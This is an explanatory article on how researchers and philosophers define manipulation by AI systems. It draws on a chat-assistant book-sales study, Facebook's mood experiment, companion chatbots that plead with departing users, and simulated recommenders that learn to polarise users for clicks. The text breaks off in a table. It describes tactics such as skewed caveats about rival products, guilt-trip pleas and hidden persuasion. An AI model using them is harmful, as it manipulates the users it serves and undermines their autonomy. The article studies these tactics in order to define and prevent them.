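# Formal definitions of manipulation by AI systems

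## What a definition of manipulation has to settle

Formal definitions of manipulation by AI systems are attempts to state exactly when a system such as a chatbot or a recommendation feed manipulates a person rather than merely informing, persuading or serving them. Philosophers have long debated what counts as manipulation between humans without agreeing on a definition. Computer scientists, regulators and AI companies now need one so they can train systems not to manipulate, test whether they do, and ban the worst forms by law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but says researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

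### One purchase, five versions

Suppose a woman asks an online bookshop's chat assistant for a novel to read on a long flight. The shop earns more on one title than on the others and would like her to buy it.

If a bookshop's AI assistant lists four novels for a customer with their length, price and reader ratings, it informs her. If it argues for the shop's favourite on grounds she can check (the book is 600 pages long, and she said she liked the author's last one), it engages in rational persuasion, which is influence through reasons that a person can see and weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also requires the persuader's goals to be transparent, so presumably the assistant would have to mention the shop's profit margin on the book too.

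An assistant might coerce a customer by announcing that her loyalty discount will lapse unless she buys a particular novel. Her reasoning is intact, but she gives in because her other choices have become worse. Deception changes her beliefs, for example when the assistant deliberately tells her that the novel won a prize it never won.

In the last version, everything the assistant says is true. It describes the favoured novel warmly and at length, and gives each rival a small reservation ("some readers find it slow") that would apply equally to the favoured book. The user can still choose any of the books and believes nothing false about them, though she may well be wrong to think the assistant is impartial. People often use the word "manipulation" for cases like this.

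All five versions are forms of influence, a neutral word for any change that a system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences, emotions or behaviour. Authors differ on how the narrower terms relate to each other. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion as a separate category.

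The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives good reasons not to define manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may work on a smoker's feelings without telling him anything new. A candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what she is like on a normal day. That definition would include both, but few people would call either one manipulation. There is still dispute about nudges, which change how a choice is presented without taking any option away, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level.

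The fifth version of the bookshop is close to a real experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue of Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chat assistant that ran on one of five leading language models. A random fifth of the titles counted as "sponsored", so a buyer choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Afterwards the participants reported whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering.

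| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

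The models rarely fabricated anything. The two tactics that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were caveats about the rival books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. This is a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation, but it matches the bookshop case in which nobody lies.

### Four questions

Whether the assistant manipulated those readers depends on four questions that Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) drew from the earlier literature in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: whether the system gains from changing the person, whether it acts as if it intends to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it damages the person's reasoning or interests. Existing definitions require different combinations of these conditions, and each is harder to judge in a machine than in a salesman.

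A definition of manipulation has to settle whose gain counts. A salesman on commission gains money from a sale, but the models in the book experiment gained nothing. They were told to promote certain titles in the text that set up each conversation, after their training was over. If the shop had been real, it would have gained from the sales. A definition that counts the operator's gain would therefore cover this case, but one that counts only what the system gains from its own training would not. Explaining what it could mean for a system to gain something requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

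### Policy, reward and the influence diagram

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it has observed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) represents a policy as a set of probabilities π(d | pa_D), where d is an action and pa_D is the information available when the system acts. For example, a shopping assistant's policy might be to recommend a thriller with probability 0.7 after a particular conversation.

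Reward is a number that training pushes the system to increase, such as clicks, purchases or user ratings. In the simplest kind of training, the system acts many times and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions followed by high reward more probable. If compliments before a recommendation raise the ratings, compliments will tend to become more common, even if no engineer thought of them. A system has an incentive to change something when changing it would raise the reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it if there is too little data or the model is too weak.

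To find a system's incentives before it does any harm, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, the things they affect and the quantity the system is trained to increase. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses squares for decisions, circles for ordinary features of the world, and diamonds for utility nodes, which hold the quantity being increased. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means "causally affects". An arrow into a square means that the system can observe whatever the arrow comes from before it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

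Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use an example with three nodes. A recommendation system chooses which posts to show (the square), the posts affect the user's opinion (the circle), and both the posts and the opinion affect the number of clicks (the diamond):

posts → opinion → clicks

posts → clicks

Two paths lead from the square to the diamond. On the direct path, the user clicks because the post suits the opinion she already has. On the other, the post changes her opinion, and the new opinion makes her click.

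An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a post that suits the user's present opinion gets a click 30 times in 100. A polarising post would get only 25 if her opinion stayed the same, but it shifts her opinion, and she then clicks 45 times in 100. An optimal policy, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, maximises expected utility, which here is the expected number of clicks, so it shows the polarising post. Through the direct route alone, that post would get fewer clicks than the other, so its whole advantage comes from changing the user. The designers in the example want posts that fit her interests and do not want her made more predictable, but the diamond contains only clicks, and a click counts the same by either route. The formal test for an incentive to influence someone starts from the path through the middle node.

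The method depends on drawing the right graph. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which nodes to include for a real training set-up, or how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. This graph also has no node for whether the user noticed what was happening or whether her new opinion is worse than her old one.

### Intent, concealment and damage

A definition has to settle whether manipulation requires intent. A salesman who disparages rival books usually does so on purpose, but there is no agreement that a language model intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on features that no designer planned but that we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could conclude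 that manipulation doesn't require intent, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or that the designers are at fault for taking too little care. The most useful approach for formal work is to define intent by behaviour: a system has "as-if" intent to produce an effect when it acts as a planner aiming at that effect would. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. The book experiment is an easy case because a person typed the instruction to persuade. Chatbots that learn from users' approval are a hard case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such training may reward models for manipulating people without anyone wanting that result.

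Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A buyer may not know, for example, that a system is operating, that it favours certain products, or which tactics it uses, and it is not obvious which kind of ignorance should count. Salvi and colleagues warned one group at the outset and labelled every sponsored book, and more than half of that group still chose one. The researchers suspect that readers learned about the product from the label but not about the slant in the conversation. The influence was not hidden from this group if a definition requires only that the sponsorship be disclosed, but it quite possibly was if the definition requires the person to grasp how the influence works.

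Covertness is also awkward to measure, because asking participants about steering can put the idea in their heads. Concealment and effectiveness also don't go together. The search page was the least noticed version and barely influenced anyone, and models told to hide their persuasion persuaded less than models without that instruction.

The experiment is weakest on damage. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and those whom the chat had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with a negligible 1.2 points on the search page. So only a few people felt misled enough to change their minds. A dollar is a crude measure of regret, and a book is a low-stakes purchase. Still, the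 experiment shows little damage to people's interests. The assistant did quietly skew comparisons, though, which would count as damage under a definition that includes damage to a person's reasoning.

Scale complicates all four questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts ChatGPT alone at 700 million users a week, and each of them could see different text. Consumer law often judges an advert by how a reasonable person would understand it. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose argument Carroll and colleagues report, objects that this test fails when an advert is aimed at one person at a particular time of day, and that a company may generate too many versions to monitor or even recover. Tailoring is a concern more because it makes manipulation harder to prove than because it makes it more effective. Evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive is mixed, with some studies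 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finding a gain of about 3 percentage points and others little or none.

### What the definition is for

People disagree about the definition partly because they need it for different purposes. A developer who wants to train manipulation out of a model needs a quantity that can be computed for each output and that stays harmless when training optimizes for it heavily. Plausible candidates fail the second condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that rewarding a model for true statements can reward subtler deception that is harder to catch.

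A tester needs rules that different graders will apply in the same way. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, provides them for 15 tactics, including inventing evidence and citing an authority's endorsement instead of giving an argument. But a measure chosen for convenience can fail to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) mentions unfair and non-transparent influence in its definition, but then counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, two of the six models it lists succeed 98.8% of the time. A chatbot that used accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory would also count as successful. The score measures persuasive power, which is worth knowing, but not whether the persuasion was honest.

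Legislators need a threshold that a court can apply using evidence and that does not cover ordinary advertising. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues could not adopt that threshold, because research ethics forbids them to significantly harm their participants. They also want to catch a manipulative model before release, when they can observe its behaviour but it has not yet harmed anyone.

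A definition can be vaguer when it is used for moral judgement. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features such as hidden intent, the exploitation of weaknesses and tailoring to the individual, but does not require all of them. The philosopher Anne Barnhill goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and argues that for many practical purposes agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

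One definition may not serve all four purposes, and some definitions suited to one purpose would work badly for another. For example, if a developer trained a model using the law's threshold of significant harm, the model would be free to use any trick that harms the user less than that, including every trick in the bookshop example.

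## Must manipulation be hidden? Facebook's mood experiment and companion chatbots' goodbyes

Two studies of real products suggest that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden to work, although people often assume it does because anyone who notices it can resist it. Facebook secretly changed what people saw in their feeds, which barely affected them. Companion chatbots openly plead with people who try to end a conversation, and experiments suggest that this keeps some of them talking.

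### Facebook's mood experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether the emotions in their friends' posts would affect their own. An algorithm was already choosing what appeared in the News Feed, the main stream of friends' posts, since friends usually write more than one person can read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used software that classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list.

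One group then saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the relevant kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance, depending on the user's ID number, of being left out each time the user viewed the feed. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers needed two controls because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so removing a tenth of the positive posts takes more out of the feed than removing a tenth of the negative ones.

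The researchers counted the emotional words in people's own updates that week. Per ten thousand words, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per ten thousand. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, and by a common rule of thumb even 0.2 is small. Word counts also can't show how anyone felt, since someone whose friends seem gloomy might hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

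Kramer and colleagues argue that tiny effects still matter at Facebook's scale. In early 2013, even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But the experiment would have looked manipulative whatever the size of the effect, because Facebook tried to change people's moods, in one group for the worse, by a method they had little chance of noticing. The paper describes people catching emotions "without their awareness".

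Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014) that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that its practices may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) avoided the problem by observing a random sample of Twitter users without changing what they saw.

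The complaint about consent is separate from the complaint about manipulation, though. If Facebook had secretly tested two shades of blue, it would have had no better consent, but few people would say it had manipulated anyone.

### Companion chatbots that plead

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more when people use them longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers held 200 conversations on each app. In each conversation, a language model wrote the user's side of four exchanges, the researchers then sent a goodbye, and two people classified the chatbot's reply.

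The researchers classified 37.4% of the replies on five of the apps as using at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 conversations, so the rate across all six apps was about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

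These figures measure what the apps produce, but not how often real users encounter it. In three other chatbot datasets, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones. On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some users may pick a possessive character because they enjoy the role-play.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send it a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

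| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Protest that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complaint that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

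The researchers' headline result is that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement by "up to 14x", measured by the number of messages after the hint. In absolute terms, the hint added about 80 seconds. Some of that is probably ordinary turn-taking, since people naturally respond to "one more thing" by asking "what is it?" and have less reason to reply to a neutral goodbye. The experimenters also told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave.

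Questionnaires showed that enjoyment explained none of the reason people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time. Guilt explained nothing, even though several of the replies look designed to cause it. The researchers suspect that guilt needs a longer relationship than one short chat. They also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it.

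In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Another 1,137 people, who only read a short exchange, rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The plea and the arm-grabbing also made them more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not.

### Hidden influence and the guilt trip

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend the best-known version of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. They define hidden influence as influence that a person is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. On their account, influence that the target sees through is only attempted manipulation.

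The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks the theory that manipulation must be hidden is false, but his paper *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) explains its appeal well. Suppose a person can see exactly how someone is steering them. If they go along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. That seems to leave no room for manipulation unless the steering is hidden.

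Facebook's experiment fits the theory, but its control groups also lost posts without knowing it, as does anyone who uses an ordinary ranked feed. The natural reply is that covertness is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. In Klenk's example, a patient may never notice the nurse who assists at his operation, but she isn't manipulating him. A defender of the theory could add that the influencer must be trying to change how people feel or choose, which would separate the experimental groups from the control groups.

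Another difficulty concerns autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, read Susser and colleagues as committed to the claim that manipulation always reduces its target's autonomy. It is hard to see much loss of autonomy in the Facebook experiment, which changed one word per thousand in users' posts.

The standard objection to the theory is the guilt trip. When a chatbot tells a user that it exists only for him and begs him to stay, he can see that the reply is meant to keep him there by playing on his sympathy. Most people would still call this manipulation. Nagging and peer pressure raise the same problem.

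One reply is that the manipulator's aim is hidden even if the influence is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This doesn't fit a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, since they know exactly what he wants. It fits companion apps better, because the plea presents the motive as loneliness, while the company may earn money from subscriptions and adverts. But even if the app displayed a notice explaining how the company profits when users stay, the plea would still be a guilt trip and might well still work.

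Another reply is that the mechanism is hidden. The political theorist Alan Ware counts an influence as covert if the target doesn't know or understand how it is working on her. A user may recognise the plea as an attempt to keep her in the conversation without realising that habitual politeness keeps her typing. This reply is better, but it would make almost any effective influence partly hidden, since few people understand why a joke or a good lecture wins them over.

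De Freitas and colleagues' results bear on this but don't settle it. Many participants kept answering politely after replies that other participants rated as manipulative, which suggests that recognising a tactic doesn't always defeat it. But the raters were not the people who chatted with Jessie, so the results don't show whether those who stayed longest had noticed the tactic. The theory is best supported by the hint of one more thing to say, which sounds friendly, had the largest effect and provoked no more desire to quit than a neutral goodbye.

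### Bypassing reason, and a manipulator with good arguments

Other theories define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. On the strictest version, manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal adverts do. Facebook's experiment comes fairly close to this, if it changed moods at all. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply reacting to their friends' news, because bad news should then have had a stronger effect than good news, and it didn't. A companion chatbot's plea doesn't bypass reason in this sense, because the user has to understand it and decide what to do about it.

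Defenders of the view that manipulation bypasses a person's rational capacities usually broaden it to include subverting those capacities. The broader view would cover a plea that makes someone give too much weight to a chatbot's supposed feelings. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that even this version is false, because a person can manipulate someone using only sound arguments.

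In Gorin's example, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that are easy to check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read the man's diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you the whole time. Yet he never gave you a bad reason, stirred up an emotion that clouded your judgement or exploited a bias.

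Because the man leaves without ever telling the lie, Gorin says, the lie gives you no reason to distrust him. You were right to trust him for those two months. If he had stayed, a defender could say that the coming lie was a good reason to distrust him and that he stopped you from responding to that reason.

One decent reply is that he was only preparing to manipulate you and never did. Another is that his plan was important evidence about his character, whether or not he carried it out, and that hiding it left you to reason from incomplete information. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* discusses a more ordinary case of this kind, in which the persuader offers a sound argument but suppresses evidence that the listener would find relevant. The bookshop assistant that mentions drawbacks only for rival books does much the same. A defender can plausibly say that both subvert reason by controlling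 what information the listener has.

If that reply succeeds, the view is still defensible, but it must count a hidden plan as damage to the listener's reasoning, which brings it close to the hidden-influence theory. If the reply fails, damage to reasoning is a common feature of manipulation but not part of its definition. Either way, a tester who checked only whether a chatbot's arguments were sound would not detect a manipulator like Gorin's.

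### Trickery and pressure

Trickery theories explain why guilt trips are manipulative without requiring them to be hidden. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator leads the victim astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make a belief, desire or emotion fall short of its standard. As far as anyone knows, a user has no reason to feel guilty about closing an app, so a plea designed to make her feel guilty is manipulative. This holds even though guilt explained none of the effect in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, because Noggle's definition, unlike Susser and colleagues', requires only an attempt.

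Facebook's experiment is harder to classify. The friends' posts were genuine, and there is nothing wrong with feeling a little low after reading gloomy ones, but the feed gave a distorted sample of how those friends were doing. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting state has to be faulty by the influencer's standards or by objective ones. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's standards, and there is no sign that the researchers considered their users' moods faulty. By objective standards, there is at least a case that Facebook tricked its users.

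Some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, because nagging involves no trick. An early example, from a 1986 book on informed consent, is a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Leaving a chatbot that pleads with you to stay is awkward in a similar way, and the polite replies suggest that people felt this. Facebook put no pressure on anyone, which is a serious problem only for the view that all manipulation is pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

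The easy solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers the chatbots and, on the objective version of trickery, arguably Facebook's experiment. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post in a series by Klenk, objects that such lists do not explain what their items have in common. If they have nothing in common, it is unclear why they should all get the same moral response or fall under the same ban.

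Noggle's more recent answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the Mistake Account, is that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one against the person's own better judgement. Someone who announces three times that she is leaving and is still typing five minutes later is a good example of someone making such a choice. But a person who spends ten seconds on a polite reply may think politeness is worth the time. Since most reactions to Jessie were brief, it isn't clear that many of them were mistakes.

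### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own theory is that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to act, think or feel a certain way, but showing them reasons to do so isn't why the manipulator chose the method. Klenk later calls this indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" wrongly suggests laziness. A manipulator can plan with great care and still be indifferent to whether the target has good reasons.

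Klenk's theory covers Facebook, which removed posts by word list and ID number and was not trying to give anyone a reason to feel better or worse. It also covers Gorin's liar, who gave good arguments because they would earn trust. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companion apps' pleas come from training, developers' instructions or something else, but this may not matter much for Klenk's theory. A model might plead because training rewarded longer conversations, or because it had picked up the habits of clingy characters in fiction. In either case, the plea would not be there to show the user a good reason to stay.

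The theory is very broad, however. It seems to count as manipulators both a candidate who dresses up for an interview to make a good impression and a salesman who mentions a real advantage of a product only because it sells. Klenk could reply that a salesman who would drop the claim on learning that it was false is partly guided by reasons. A defender could accept that the candidate is manipulating the interviewer but say that this is harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. But if manipulation includes dressing up for a job interview, a regulator can't simply ban it and will need another test, such as harm, to pick out the bad cases.

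The carelessness account still handles these examples better than its rivals, since it covers Facebook's experiment, the chatbots and Gorin's liar with a single condition. In practice, though, it is hard to find out why a system produced a particular reply. If a plea contains no good reason, one can often guess. But when a chatbot gives accurate, relevant reasons, the transcript alone won't show whether it gave them because they were good or because they worked.

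### The dispute in official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* broadly supports the view that manipulation must be hidden, since its definition requires that the target lack full awareness or understanding. Google DeepMind's definition is instead based on damage to a person's reasoning.

The word "full" makes the report's condition much weaker than Susser and colleagues' version. A user who recognises a chatbot's plea as an attempt to keep her talking is not under hidden influence in their sense, but she may still lack full understanding. The report's definition can therefore include guilt trips, but it also includes a great deal else.

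As with the labelled books in the bookshop experiment, whether a plea counts as manipulation depends on how much the user has to understand, and the definition's wording sets no threshold. Most of the pleas are not manipulation if she only has to see that the chatbot is trying to make her stay, but nearly all of them are if she also has to know why she finds it hard to leave.

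## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A system's designers know what they trained it to increase, even though a transcript rarely shows why it produced particular words. Some researchers therefore start from the training set-up and ask whether the system would score higher by changing its users. Their usual example is a recommendation feed, because a system that shows someone hundreds of posts has many chances to affect what she clicks on later.

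### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues turn this question into a definition. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, such as a user's opinions, if controlling X is a means to a higher score. To test for one, imagine that the system could choose its effect on X separately from everything else its action does. There is an incentive if that choice would make a difference. In symbols, for every optimal policy π*,

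E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D]

The right-hand side is the utility the system can expect when it acts optimally on the information it has, pa_D. The left-hand side is the utility it can expect when it takes the same action but X has the value it would have had if the system had done d instead. If the two sides differ for some d, part of the utility depends on how the system's action affects X. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains an earlier version of the definition more simply, as meaning that the system can benefit from controlling X, or would lose utility if it lost that control.

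Everitt and colleagues also prove that a causal influence diagram admits such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through X to the utility. A diagram has arrows but no numbers, so "admits" means that some set of numbers would create the incentive. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, but the absence of a path rules one out.

In the earlier recommender diagram, the user's opinion lies on such a path. Everitt and colleagues' full version also has a node for her original opinions. The system would do better if those opinions had made her easier to please, but it can't change them, so it has no incentive of this kind to control that node. Side effects don't create such an incentive either. If every optimal policy made the user gloomy but her mood didn't affect clicks, the system would have no incentive to control her mood.

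### A feed with two posts

Suppose a system shows a user two posts in a row and scores a point for each click. While her views are neutral, she clicks a neutral post with probability 0.5 and an inflammatory one with probability 0.4. A single inflammatory post polarises her, and from then on she clicks inflammatory posts with probability 0.9. Assume that she still clicks neutral posts half the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

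Two neutral posts get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks, and two inflammatory posts get 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. A mixed pair gets 0.9 in either order. The best plan is therefore to polarise her, although a system that maximised only the next click would show a neutral post both times. Polarising her loses 0.1 of a click now and gains 0.4 of a click later, so it is the better plan whenever a later click counts for more than a quarter as much as an immediate one.

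Applying the definition means keeping the two inflammatory posts but giving the user the opinions she would have had after two neutral ones. She then clicks each post with probability 0.4, for an expected total of 0.8 clicks. Because this total differs from 1.3, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

If polarisation raised her click rate to only 0.55, two inflammatory posts would earn 0.95 and the system would do better with neutral ones. The diagram would look the same, but the incentive to polarise her would be gone. If polarisation also made her click fewer neutral posts, the system would again have an incentive, this time to keep her neutral. So the definition identifies when a system gains from controlling someone's opinions, but not whether the control is bad for her. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram alone also can't show how strong the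 incentive is.

### Simulated users in 2020 and 2021

Researchers first used small simulations to study whether training leads a system to act on such an incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it even with ample data and capacity. A designer might try to hide the incentive to polarise users by training the system to optimise only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change in the training method could still lead the system to act on the incentive.

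The researchers began with a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the learning algorithm to ignore future reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own learning still ignored future reward, but the selection between agents favoured those that happened to give up points now for more later.

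Q-learning, another common algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This happens because an agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly sees the results of cooperating just after it has cooperated, and of defecting just after it has defected, so it overestimates the short-term value of cooperating.

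Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with several types of user. A small neural network predicted which kind of article each user would click and put that kind at the top. The simulation was designed so that users became more interested in the topic they saw there, and types of user who liked the top article visited more often. The researchers ran 20 trials using population-based training with 20 recommenders, and matching trials without it.

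Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made the user base change faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The better accuracy does not seem to explain all of this. When the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy, population-based training was associated with more change in users above 60% accuracy, though with less at low accuracy.

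Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that current research on recommenders that plan ahead does not use this training method. They used Q-learning, a simpler method related to those in that research, and set it up to take future rewards into account. Their system made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scored a point per click. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked left-wing articles 40% of the time and the others 10% of the time.

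In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side made her more likely to click articles from her own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. They based this on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they greatly simplified the effect.

With partisan users, the system learned a strategy in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mainly showed her articles from the other side, which she seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked more often. With the centrist, whom nothing in the simulation could polarise, it recommended what she already liked. The three-phase strategy reappeared each time the researchers retrained the system, and it carried over to partisan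 users outside the training set.

The logic is the same as with the two posts. The recommender loses about 0.3 of a click each time it shows the strong left user a right-wing article. If she reached the ceiling with 15 recommendations left, she would click about five more times than before.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and define it in two stages. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's preferences. The system "exploits" tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. The second stage is useful because it concerns what the system learned, not only what it could have gained.

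They also report that a crude rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. They find this worrying, since the system learned to polarise people when a safer policy was nearly as good. But the comparison makes the crude rule look a little safer than it is. About a third of its random recommendations to a partisan would come from the opposing side, so it polarised her somewhat by accident and then earned more reward as a result.

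Both simulations are evidence about learning algorithms but not about people, because the researchers programmed the users' reactions. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose plain Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Their result therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in their small simulation, but not that the larger neural networks in commercial recommenders would find it. The simulations did show that a system can benefit from changing its users without being told to plan ahead.

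### Scoring the system as if the user had not changed

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing the reward. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of real clicks. The model must predict what the original user would click. One way to achieve this is to train it on how many clicks each post receives when the system offers it on its own. In the example with two posts, this model would predict 0.4 clicks for each inflammatory post, so the recommender would gain nothing by polarising anyone.

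Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a plausible case, since few designers would want to write down which beliefs a feed should reward. A path-specific objective counts all the effects of an action on the score except those that pass through the delicate state. The designers compute the score as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. Choosing that default is a separate problem, but the simplest option is to hold the state where it was when the system made its decision.

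For the two posts, this means scoring the system as if the user stayed neutral. Two inflammatory posts now earn 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and two neutral posts still earn 1.0, so the system shows neutral posts. The table adds two variations in which the objective doesn't prevent the inflammatory feed.

| User | Two neutral posts | Two inflammatory posts, real clicks | Two inflammatory posts, path-specific score | System shows |
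|---|---|---|---|---|
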